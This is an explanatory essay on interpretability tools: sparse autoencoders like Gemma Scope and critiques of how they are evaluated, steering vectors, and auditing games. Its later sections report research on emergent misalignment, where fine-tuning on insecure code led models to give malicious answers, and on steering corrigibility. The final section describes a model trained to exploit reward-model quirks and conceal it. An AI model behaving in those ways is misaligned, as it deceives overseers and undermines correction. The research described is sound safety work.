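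A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent many more concepts than they have neurons. An activation in Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, which could represent only 2,304 concepts if each concept needed its own number. But a concept can also correspond to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers, and many thousands of directions fit into the same space if they overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at a time, though it makes each number a mixture of many concepts.

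Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. Training them for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Google DeepMind trained a large set for its Gemma 2 models and published it in 2024 as Gemma Scope.

### From an activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, which gives the strength of each feature and consists mostly of zeros. The decoder uses f to build x̂, an approximation of the original activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write this as:

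f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The tables W and the offsets b are numbers that the autoencoder learns in training. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. JumpReLU is a rule that decides which features count as active:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Each feature has its own threshold θ, also learned in training.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and the autoencoder has three features: "camping" with direction (1, 0), "bedding" with direction (0, 1) and "sleeping bag" with direction (0.6, 0.8). All the offsets are zero, the thresholds are all 4, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The encoder's scores are 3.1 for camping, 3.9 for bedding and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98 for sleeping bag. Only the last is above 4, so f = (0, 0, 4.98). The decoder multiplies 4.98 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.99,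 3.98), so one active feature is enough to approximate both of the original numbers.

Earlier autoencoders used a simpler rule, ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero. A ReLU autoencoder could set camping and bedding to zero by subtracting 4 from every score, but this would also reduce sleeping bag from 4.98 to 0.98 and make the rebuilt activation far too small. JumpReLU avoids this because its threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing the feature's strength.

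Training minimises two things at once:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. In the example, the sleeping-bag feature alone has an error of about 0.02, so its loss is 0.02 + λ. With different thresholds, the camping and bedding features could be active instead and rebuild x perfectly, for a loss of 2λ. Using two features gives the lower loss if λ is 0.01 (0.02 against 0.03), but using one does if λ is 0.1 (0.12 against 0.20).

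This calculation doesn't depend on whether the language model itself has a concept of a sleeping bag. If camping and bedding often occur together, a combined feature lowers the loss even if the model always handles them separately. Lieberum and colleagues list as an open problem whether autoencoders learn "spurious compositions" of independent features.

There is also no correct value of λ, so the researchers trained several autoencoders with different degrees of sparsity for each place in the model. They measured accuracy by replacing x with x̂ in the model and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. An autoencoder with more features rebuilds activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but the extra features don't always represent new concepts. Sometimes a feature in a small autoencoder splits into several narrower features in a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues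 write that researchers have not agreed on any reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. The company hoped other researchers would use it to apply methods developed on small models to modern ones, and to work on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, although many of the features probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders counting the versions with different sparsity.

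The autoencoders cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the running total that passes to the next layer. They cover only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Most have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and the largest have about a million.

Training Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens of text.

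An academic group may have the computing power to train one autoencoder, but not hundreds. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours to train on a single NVIDIA A100 processor. Training 400 at that rate on one processor would take more than six months, and those in Gemma Scope trained on 8 to 32 times as much text. A complete set matters most for tracing circuits, because researchers need features from many layers to follow a computation through the model. Before Gemma Scope, most work on modern models used autoencoders at a single layer, and some of the best known were for closed models such as Claude 3 Sonnet.

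In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger set for Gemma 3. It includes a transcoder for every layer, which has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder but minimises a different error:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

Here MLP(x) is the output of the layer's feed-forward network, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of it. Some of the new transcoders add a second route from input to output, W_skip x. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that part of what a feed-forward network does is a simple linear transformation. The second route can handle this part, leaving the features to describe the rest.

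| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | 9B, at three layers | All five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for every size, and cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
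| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

Chat versions matter because refusals and jailbreaks mostly concern models trained to talk to users. Lieberum and colleagues had found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked fairly well on its chat version. Using them increased the chat model's prediction error only slightly more than using autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. But they reconstructed its activations less accurately, so they may have missed some features specific to chat. For Gemma 3, the team trained the base autoencoders further on the chat models' own responses.

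Llama Scope is a similar release for Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses one of its autoencoders for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,000 features each, alongside 26 from Gemma Scope. To test what a set of features does, it subtracts their contributions from the original activation:

new activation = x − sum of (strength × direction) over the chosen features

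Subtracting the features leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It would be easier to switch them off inside the autoencoder and give the model the rebuilt activation, x̂, but x̂ is never a perfect copy, so the model's behaviour could change because of rebuilding errors rather than the missing features.

### What fine-tuning changes in Gemma 3

Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on hallucinations, identifying secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. More recently, Chopra, working alone and without an institution, used the second release in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) to study how fine-tuning changes Gemma 3 1B internally.

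Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the model on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra then ran held-out examples through the original and fine-tuned models and compared the results at layers 7, 13 and 22 using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

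Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the raw activations. At layer 22, the similarity between activations before and after training on logical inference was 0.960. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with 262,000 features, the similarity between the lists of features was 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509.) For refusals, the two figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes the features much more than the raw activations suggest.

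Some of this difference may come from the thresholds. In the camping example, changing the activation from (3.1, 3.9) to (3.1, 4.1) hardly affects its direction (the cosine similarity is above 0.999). But the bedding score is now 4.1, just over the threshold, so f changes from (0, 0, 4.98) to (0, 4.1, 5.14), and the similarity between the feature lists is only 0.78. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

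Chopra also looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then nudged the original activations in each direction and counted how many features switched on or off. For the refusal task, three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22 switched unusually many features. For tool calling, one direction did so at layer 7 and four or five at layer 22. Chopra says that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly. The evidence is mixed, since the similarity between feature lists after refusal training fell much further at layer 22 (to 0.707) than at layer 7 (to 0.898).

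Chopra looked up the affected features' descriptions on Neuronpedia and had GPT-5.4 mini sort them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety. The conclusions about which concepts changed therefore depend on whether the features are real and the descriptions are accurate.

### Good scores for random networks

Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. They give the model passages in which a feature is active, and it writes a short explanation, such as "percentage signs". Another model, or the same one, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in new passages. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high score.

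Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score means that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model;
- models with random weights, drawn so that each table of weights kept its original average and spread, with or without the original token table;
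- the checkpoint from step 0, before any training;
- a control, in which each token got a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues took 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test explanations of them. The control scored near chance. The models with random weights scored far better, and at 6.9 billion parameters their scores overlapped with those of the trained model. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of random and trained models with similar accuracy.

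A model with random weights can't have learned anything about language, but it still turns each token into its own pattern of numbers, and later layers don't completely scramble this pattern. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only for percentage signs, and the explanation "percentage signs" will predict very well when it is active. The feature is real in a sense, but it describes the input rather than anything the model has learned.

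Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, which would make sense if those layers represent more abstract concepts. It stayed low in the random models because most of their features responded to one token or a few. So the trained models did have more complex features, but the usual scores didn't detect them.

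The result also depends on the model and data. Heap and colleagues found a bigger gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes, which fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that the scores worked well for a one-layer transformer. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from those models than from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. Before that, they tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.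 Yet three of them, including JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%.

For the second test, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Some kept the feature directions fixed at random values, while others let the directions move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting values stayed at least 0.8. The second kind performed almost as well as fully trained autoencoders. Language models explained its features about equally well (0.87 against 0.90), and single features were nearly as good at identifying a topic or programming language (0.69 against 0.72). It did slightly better (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people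 speak there.

But these directions were not really random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction. Two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still bring these directions much closer to meaningful ones. With completely fixed directions, scores fell clearly on two of the tests. Editing dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When identifying topics with a single feature, however, one fixed version matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any topic by luck.

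Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. Their results show that a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that the features are real, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

Designing a better test has proved difficult. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. In one pair, "space" means outer space in the first sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the second. They checked whether the most active feature at that word was the same in both sentences, as it should be only if the meaning is the same. Let P be the share of pairs with the same feature that also have the same meaning, and R the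 share of pairs with the same meaning that have the same feature. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On GPT-2 small, the old ReLU rule scored highest, JumpReLU came second and TopK last, even though researchers had developed the newer rules to improve the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. This contradicts the test on artificial data, in which TopK did best. Lieberum and colleagues report little difference between the newer types in human ratings. An autoencoder can also get a fairly high F1 score without distinguishing meanings. Half the pairs have the same meaning, so an autoencoder with one feature per word, regardless of meaning, would have R = 1 and P = 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Minegishi and colleagues also report how often the features differ when the meanings differ, and by that measure autoencoders in later layers did better.

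### Different features from the same data

A separate problem is that two autoencoders can find different features in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one feed-forward network in Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both, and only the random starting values differed.

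The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in the first autoencoder with one in the second, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The researchers also trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, but about 35% of the features in any one of the nine still had no match in the other eight.

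Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unmatched features also made sense. One unmatched feature was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words in foreign languages.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Two people who index the same book will likewise choose different entries, and either index can help a reader. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and then check, for example, that it would never lie. If each autoencoder misses many interpretable features, failing to find one for deception is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

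It isn't certain how far these figures apply to Gemma Scope, because Paulo and Belrose tested TopK, ReLU and Gated autoencoders but not JumpReLU. Agreement was higher for the older types, and earlier studies had found that small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Agreement also increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size.

Nobody could answer the question with the first Gemma Scope alone, because Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in it. The shared seed also affected research based on the release. Lieberum and colleagues had listed whether features persist from one layer to the next as an open problem, and Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose, who learned about the shared seed from the Google DeepMind team, argue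 that the matches probably depended on it. Autoencoders that start from the same random values may end up with similar features in similar positions for that reason alone. Balagansky and colleagues might still be right, but they would need autoencoders with different seeds to show it. Gemma Scope 2 includes some, for one combination of size and sparsity at selected layers.

### Whether the features are useful

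Even if autoencoders don't find a model's true concepts, they could still be useful in practice. One way to test this is to compare them with ordinary probes. A company that wants to detect requests for help with a crime, for example, can use labelled examples to train a probe either directly on the activations or on the features from an autoencoder. The direct probe has an advantage because it can use everything in the activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

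Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that autoencoder features generalise poorly across tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues list these results with AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, as cases in which autoencoders underperformed. The Google DeepMind results are especially hard to dismiss as hostile criticism, because the same team had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed.

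The team then gave less priority to basic research on autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post for other researchers, says so in its opening summary and adds that the team still hopes the tools will be useful. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company's announcement for a general audience, doesn't mention the change. It compares the tools to a microscope that lets researchers "look inside models, see what they're thinking about". Given the tests of the previous two years, that claim is too strong. An autoencoder suggests what an activation might represent, but researchers need other evidence to confirm it.

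Defenders of autoencoders argue that critics test them on the wrong task. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts." Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know which concept they are looking for. Autoencoders don't need labels and might reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for.

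This is a good answer to the probing results, because losing to a probe on a known concept doesn't show that autoencoders are bad at finding unknown ones. It is a weaker answer to Heap and colleagues, because a researcher who discovers an unexpected feature still has to find out whether the model learned it, and a convincing explanation of the feature doesn't settle that. It is safest to treat the feature as a hypothesis and test it by other means, such as changing it in the original model and checking for a predicted effect on new prompts.

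Researchers have also tried to improve the autoencoders and the tests. One known flaw is feature absorption, in which a specific feature keeps a more general one from activating. A feature for words that start with L might fail to respond to "lion" because a separate lion feature is already active. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a method called Matryoshka, which reduces absorption and, the company says, fixes certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. But Matryoshka autoencoders were among the three types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in the artificial data. Because the features in that data were all independent, Korznikov and colleagues also ran tests on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose artificial features are correlated, as concepts in real text tend to be.

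Most of this criticism depended on open models. Heap and colleagues needed Pythia's step 0 checkpoint to compare a trained model with its untrained state, and Paulo and Belrose needed the activations of Pythia and Llama to train autoencoders with different seeds. Neither team could have done this with Claude 3 Sonnet. Publishing the autoencoders also helped, because it exposed the shared seed as a problem for other people's research. But the main critics trained their own autoencoders, so they relied more on published model weights than on Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues had asked for such work from the start. Their list of open problems has a section on "red-teaming SAEs", whose first question is whether autoencoders really find the "true" concepts in a model.

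## Steering experiments on open models

A direction in a model's activations, whether it comes from a sparse autoencoder or from labelled examples, is only a guess about what the model uses. Researchers can test the guess by adding the direction to the activations while the model generates text and checking whether the text changes. This is called steering, and the added direction is a steering vector. Because steering requires access to activations, most published experiments use open models such as GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

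### Making and adding a vector

The most common recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The software then adds a multiple of v at the chosen layer while the model answers a new prompt:

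new h = h + α × v

Here h is the model's own activation and α is the strength. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. The weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when the software stops adding the vector.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Three polite answers give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three rude answers to the same questions give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is v = (2, 0). The second number in v is 0 because its average is the same in both sets. If a new prompt produces h = (1, 4), a strength of 1 changes it to (3, 4) and a strength of −1 changes it to (−1, 4). A strength of 10 gives (21, 4), which is so far outside the range of the recorded activations that the later layers may produce nonsense.

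Accidental differences between the two sets do not cancel out. If the polite answers also happened to be longer, v would partly represent length.

A sound steering experiment needs several controls. Researchers should also steer with random vectors of similar size, because an effect that those vectors produce too is not evidence about the steering vector v in particular. They should try several values of the steering strength α, including zero and negative ones, to see whether the effect grows with α and reverses with its sign. They should also check that the text is still fluent, since a model that repeats "wedding" over and over would score well on a count of wedding words. The test prompts should be different from those used to compute v.

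*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows several of these rules. The researchers compute a steering vector at layer 40 from half of their 100 items and test it on the other half. The model always picks its most probable token, so random sampling can't explain a difference between two steering strengths. They also run the model at zero strength because the original responses came from a different installation, which might have behaved slightly differently even without steering.

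### Three early methods

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". To make GPT-2 XL talk about weddings, they subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They then had the model continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". About 2% of the unsteered continuations were about weddings, compared with more than 90% when they added the vector at layer 6, the most effective layer.

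To test whether the vector works like an extra word in the prompt, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On wedding-related text, the vector reduced perplexity by 12.5%, and putting the word "weddings" before each sentence reduced it by 11%. But their effects differed on unrelated text, where the extra word raised perplexity by 13% and the vector left it almost unchanged.

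Some steering vectors failed. A "Love" vector without "Hate" subtracted left the model's continuation of "I hate you because" as hostile as before, and a wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced broken English. The researchers also tried many prompt pairs to find good ones, and each showcase example is the best of three continuations, so the examples are evidence that steering can work but not of how often it does.

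In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make Meta's first LLaMA models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on one attention head of LLaMA 7B distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, even though the model itself often gave false answers. The researchers therefore steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. Their main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. The score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

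"Inference-Time Intervention" had the best controls of the early studies. LLaMA 7B's TruthfulQA score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with the average difference between true and false answers. The direction a probe used to separate true from false answers reached only 34.8%. However, the random direction disturbed the model's ordinary predictions much less than the average difference did, and that difference in disturbance may explain part of the gap. As steering strength increased, the score rose and then fell, because the model increasingly declined to comment. The same vectors slightly improved results on three other question sets, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions.

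In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built vectors from many pairs of multiple-choice questions. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last letter, which selected either the answer showing the target behaviour or the opposite answer. They recorded activations at that letter and later added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

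One of the behaviours tested was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. A typical question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Steering at layer 13 raised this to 0.83 with a strength of 1 and lowered it to 0.45 with a strength of −1. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector. Larger strengths made the model's writing worse.

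The results for sycophancy were less convincing. The probability of a sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when the researchers subtracted the vector, but it also fell, to 0.60, when they added it. Panickssery and colleagues' claim that the method consistently steers every behaviour they tested on multiple-choice questions is too strong for this model.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these figures are averages, so steering may still fail on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs. They used Panickssery's method on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with 40 sets of questions about traits and opinions.

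For each question, they applied the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. If the difference rises from −2 to 2 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 2. If it falls from 1 to −1 over the same range on another question, the slope is −1. The average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on one question.

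This happened often. Every set contained some questions with a negative slope, and in several sets almost half the questions moved the wrong way.

This is partly because the vectors captured more than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, so a preference for one letter should have cancelled out. Yet some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. In sets with yes-or-no answers, results also depended on which word expressed the trait. These differences in labelling and wording explained a large share of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

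Steerability was similar in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77 across the sets of questions), so it seems to depend mostly on the behaviour and the examples rather than on the model. The vectors often still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, but they worked less well when those instructions changed the model's normal behaviour. This is a problem for using steering for safety, because the aim is usually to make a model do something it would not normally do.

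*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering vectors are more reliable when the differences between individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations are clearly separate. Researchers can test for both before steering. In the example of polite and rude answers, the differences are (2, −1), (3, 1) and (1, 0). Their average cosine similarity to v is 0.95, so by the first test this vector should work well. If the differences pointed in many directions, their average might not describe any of them.

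### Steering compared with prompting

Anyone can ask a chat model to talk about weddings, so to make a practical case for steering, researchers have to show that it works better than asking. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AxBench*, a benchmark for the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features and produced 144 training texts for each concept, half of which contained it.

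The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe, while each method tried to bring in the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scored 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one using half the instructions and reported results on the other half.

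They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method gives a higher rating to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1 is better than guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
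| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly best at steering, and its lead was larger on the 9B model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only steering vector that came close to fine-tuning. The standard average difference was far behind, even though it had the highest detection score.

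The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the probe, which detected concepts almost perfectly but barely steered the model. When the researchers used the training texts to choose better autoencoder features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Later layers therefore don't necessarily respond to a direction that reveals a concept.

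Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on poor descriptions of their features. Wu and colleagues had suggested that the descriptions were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, gets that label. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches between features and labels.

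Steering with these features came close to LoRA's result on AxBench but still trailed prompting. This was a big improvement, because autoencoder features had averaged only 0.17 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.59 for LoRA. The method also worked at a layer the researchers had not used to develop it.

The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because AxBench sampled its concepts from a long list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features most likely to succeed. They also chose a separate strength for each feature and present this as a change, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept in AxBench. The new result is good evidence that some autoencoder features steer well, but weak evidence about a typical feature. The method also needs labelled text, so it loses the main advantage of autoencoders.

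Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters if researchers use AxBench to test how well they can find concepts inside a model, but much less to a company choosing how to control its product.

### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

Steering vectors can be useful where prompts are not, for instance in measuring how training has changed a model. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be used this way. Their experiments on Qwen and Llama models focused on malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

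A persona vector is another difference between averages, but a researcher only has to supply a description of the trait in ordinary language. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the rest of the process is automatic. Software produces responses that do and do not show the trait, and subtracts the average activations. Subtracting the vector from a model's activations suppresses the trait, and measuring the activations along the vector gives a way to monitor it:

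trait level = h · v / ‖v‖

With v = (2, 0) from the earlier example, an activation of (1, 4) has a level of 1, and an activation of (3, 4) has a level of 3. If fine-tuning moves a model's typical activation from the first to the second, the model may have become more polite, or more malicious if v represents malice. Chen and colleagues found that such shifts tended to accompany changes in the model's behaviour. They also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning, so that the training data would push the weights less towards producing the trait, and removing it afterwards.

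Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them by addition. According to the textbook, this could make it possible to control several traits at once. Like other average differences, these vectors may capture more than the intended trait, because the responses that show a trait may also differ from the others in length, tone or subject.

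Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general, an especially worrying effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in early 2025 after training models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model, but it also appeared in an open Qwen model, so outside researchers could look for its cause.

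Soligo and colleagues did this later that year with Qwen2.5 14B. They took a misaligned version of the model and computed the average difference between its activations during bad and good answers. They then removed this direction from other misaligned versions:

new h = h − (h · u) × u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If u = (1, 0), removing the component along u changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The removal sharply reduced bad answers, even in versions of the model trained on different harmful data. This suggests that several kinds of narrow training change the model in a similar way, which would help explain why the damage spreads so widely.

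*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steering vector can cause broad misalignment without changing the model's weights. If so, a developer who adds a vector to change one narrow behaviour would also need to test the model on unrelated questions.

These experiments are good evidence that directions in the activations can influence misalignment. They don't show why training on insecure code moves a model along such a direction. The model may already represent a malicious kind of character, and strengthening that representation may be the easiest way to fit the new data, but removing the direction doesn't test this.

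### From influence to mechanism

The same limit applies to steering in general. If adding a steering vector reliably changes a behaviour and adding random vectors does not, then the steering vector causally influences that behaviour, at least for the prompts tested. Turner and colleagues limit their causal claim in this way. Li and colleagues, whose vectors doubled Alpaca's score, write that they do not claim to understand mechanistically what their intervention does.

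Steering may change a behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use to produce it. Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts, which they could change by editing layers where patching had not located them. An unusual route is less likely if the model's activations move along the direction when the behaviour appears without steering, and if removing the direction stops the behaviour. The emergent misalignment studies have some evidence of this kind, but a study that only adds a vector has none.

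Even a direction that the model uses is only one step in a computation. To explain the behaviour, researchers would also have to find the components that produce the direction and those that respond to it. Prakash and colleagues did much more of this for belief tracking in Llama 3 70B, where they correctly predicted one specific wrong answer. In a typical steering experiment, researchers predict only that a behaviour will increase or decrease, and many different mechanisms could produce that result.

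Turner and colleagues made a vector for anger by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". Adding it at layer 20 made the model's text abusive. When they instead took the difference before the first layer and added it at layer 20, it had almost no effect. The difference taken just before layer 2 made the text noticeably angrier, though some continuations became friendly instead. This suggests that the model's early layers do much of the processing that turns the word "Anger" into a direction that produces angry text, but the experiment doesn't identify which attention heads or feed-forward networks are responsible.

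## Blind tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers who propose an explanation of a model usually also judge whether it is any good. Heap and colleagues showed the danger of this by finding that features from networks with random weights got good explanation scores. A fairer test is to train a behaviour into a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can score the result. They can also give some investigators access to the model's internals and others only a chat window, and compare how well the two groups do.

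Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism and call the investigation an auditing game. Many published model organisms are fine-tuned versions of open models, so others can download them and repeat the test.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a concealed aim. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

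A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. It can have quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and a language model can learn to exploit them even though no user wants chocolate in everything. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such quirks in general and to hide that it was doing so.

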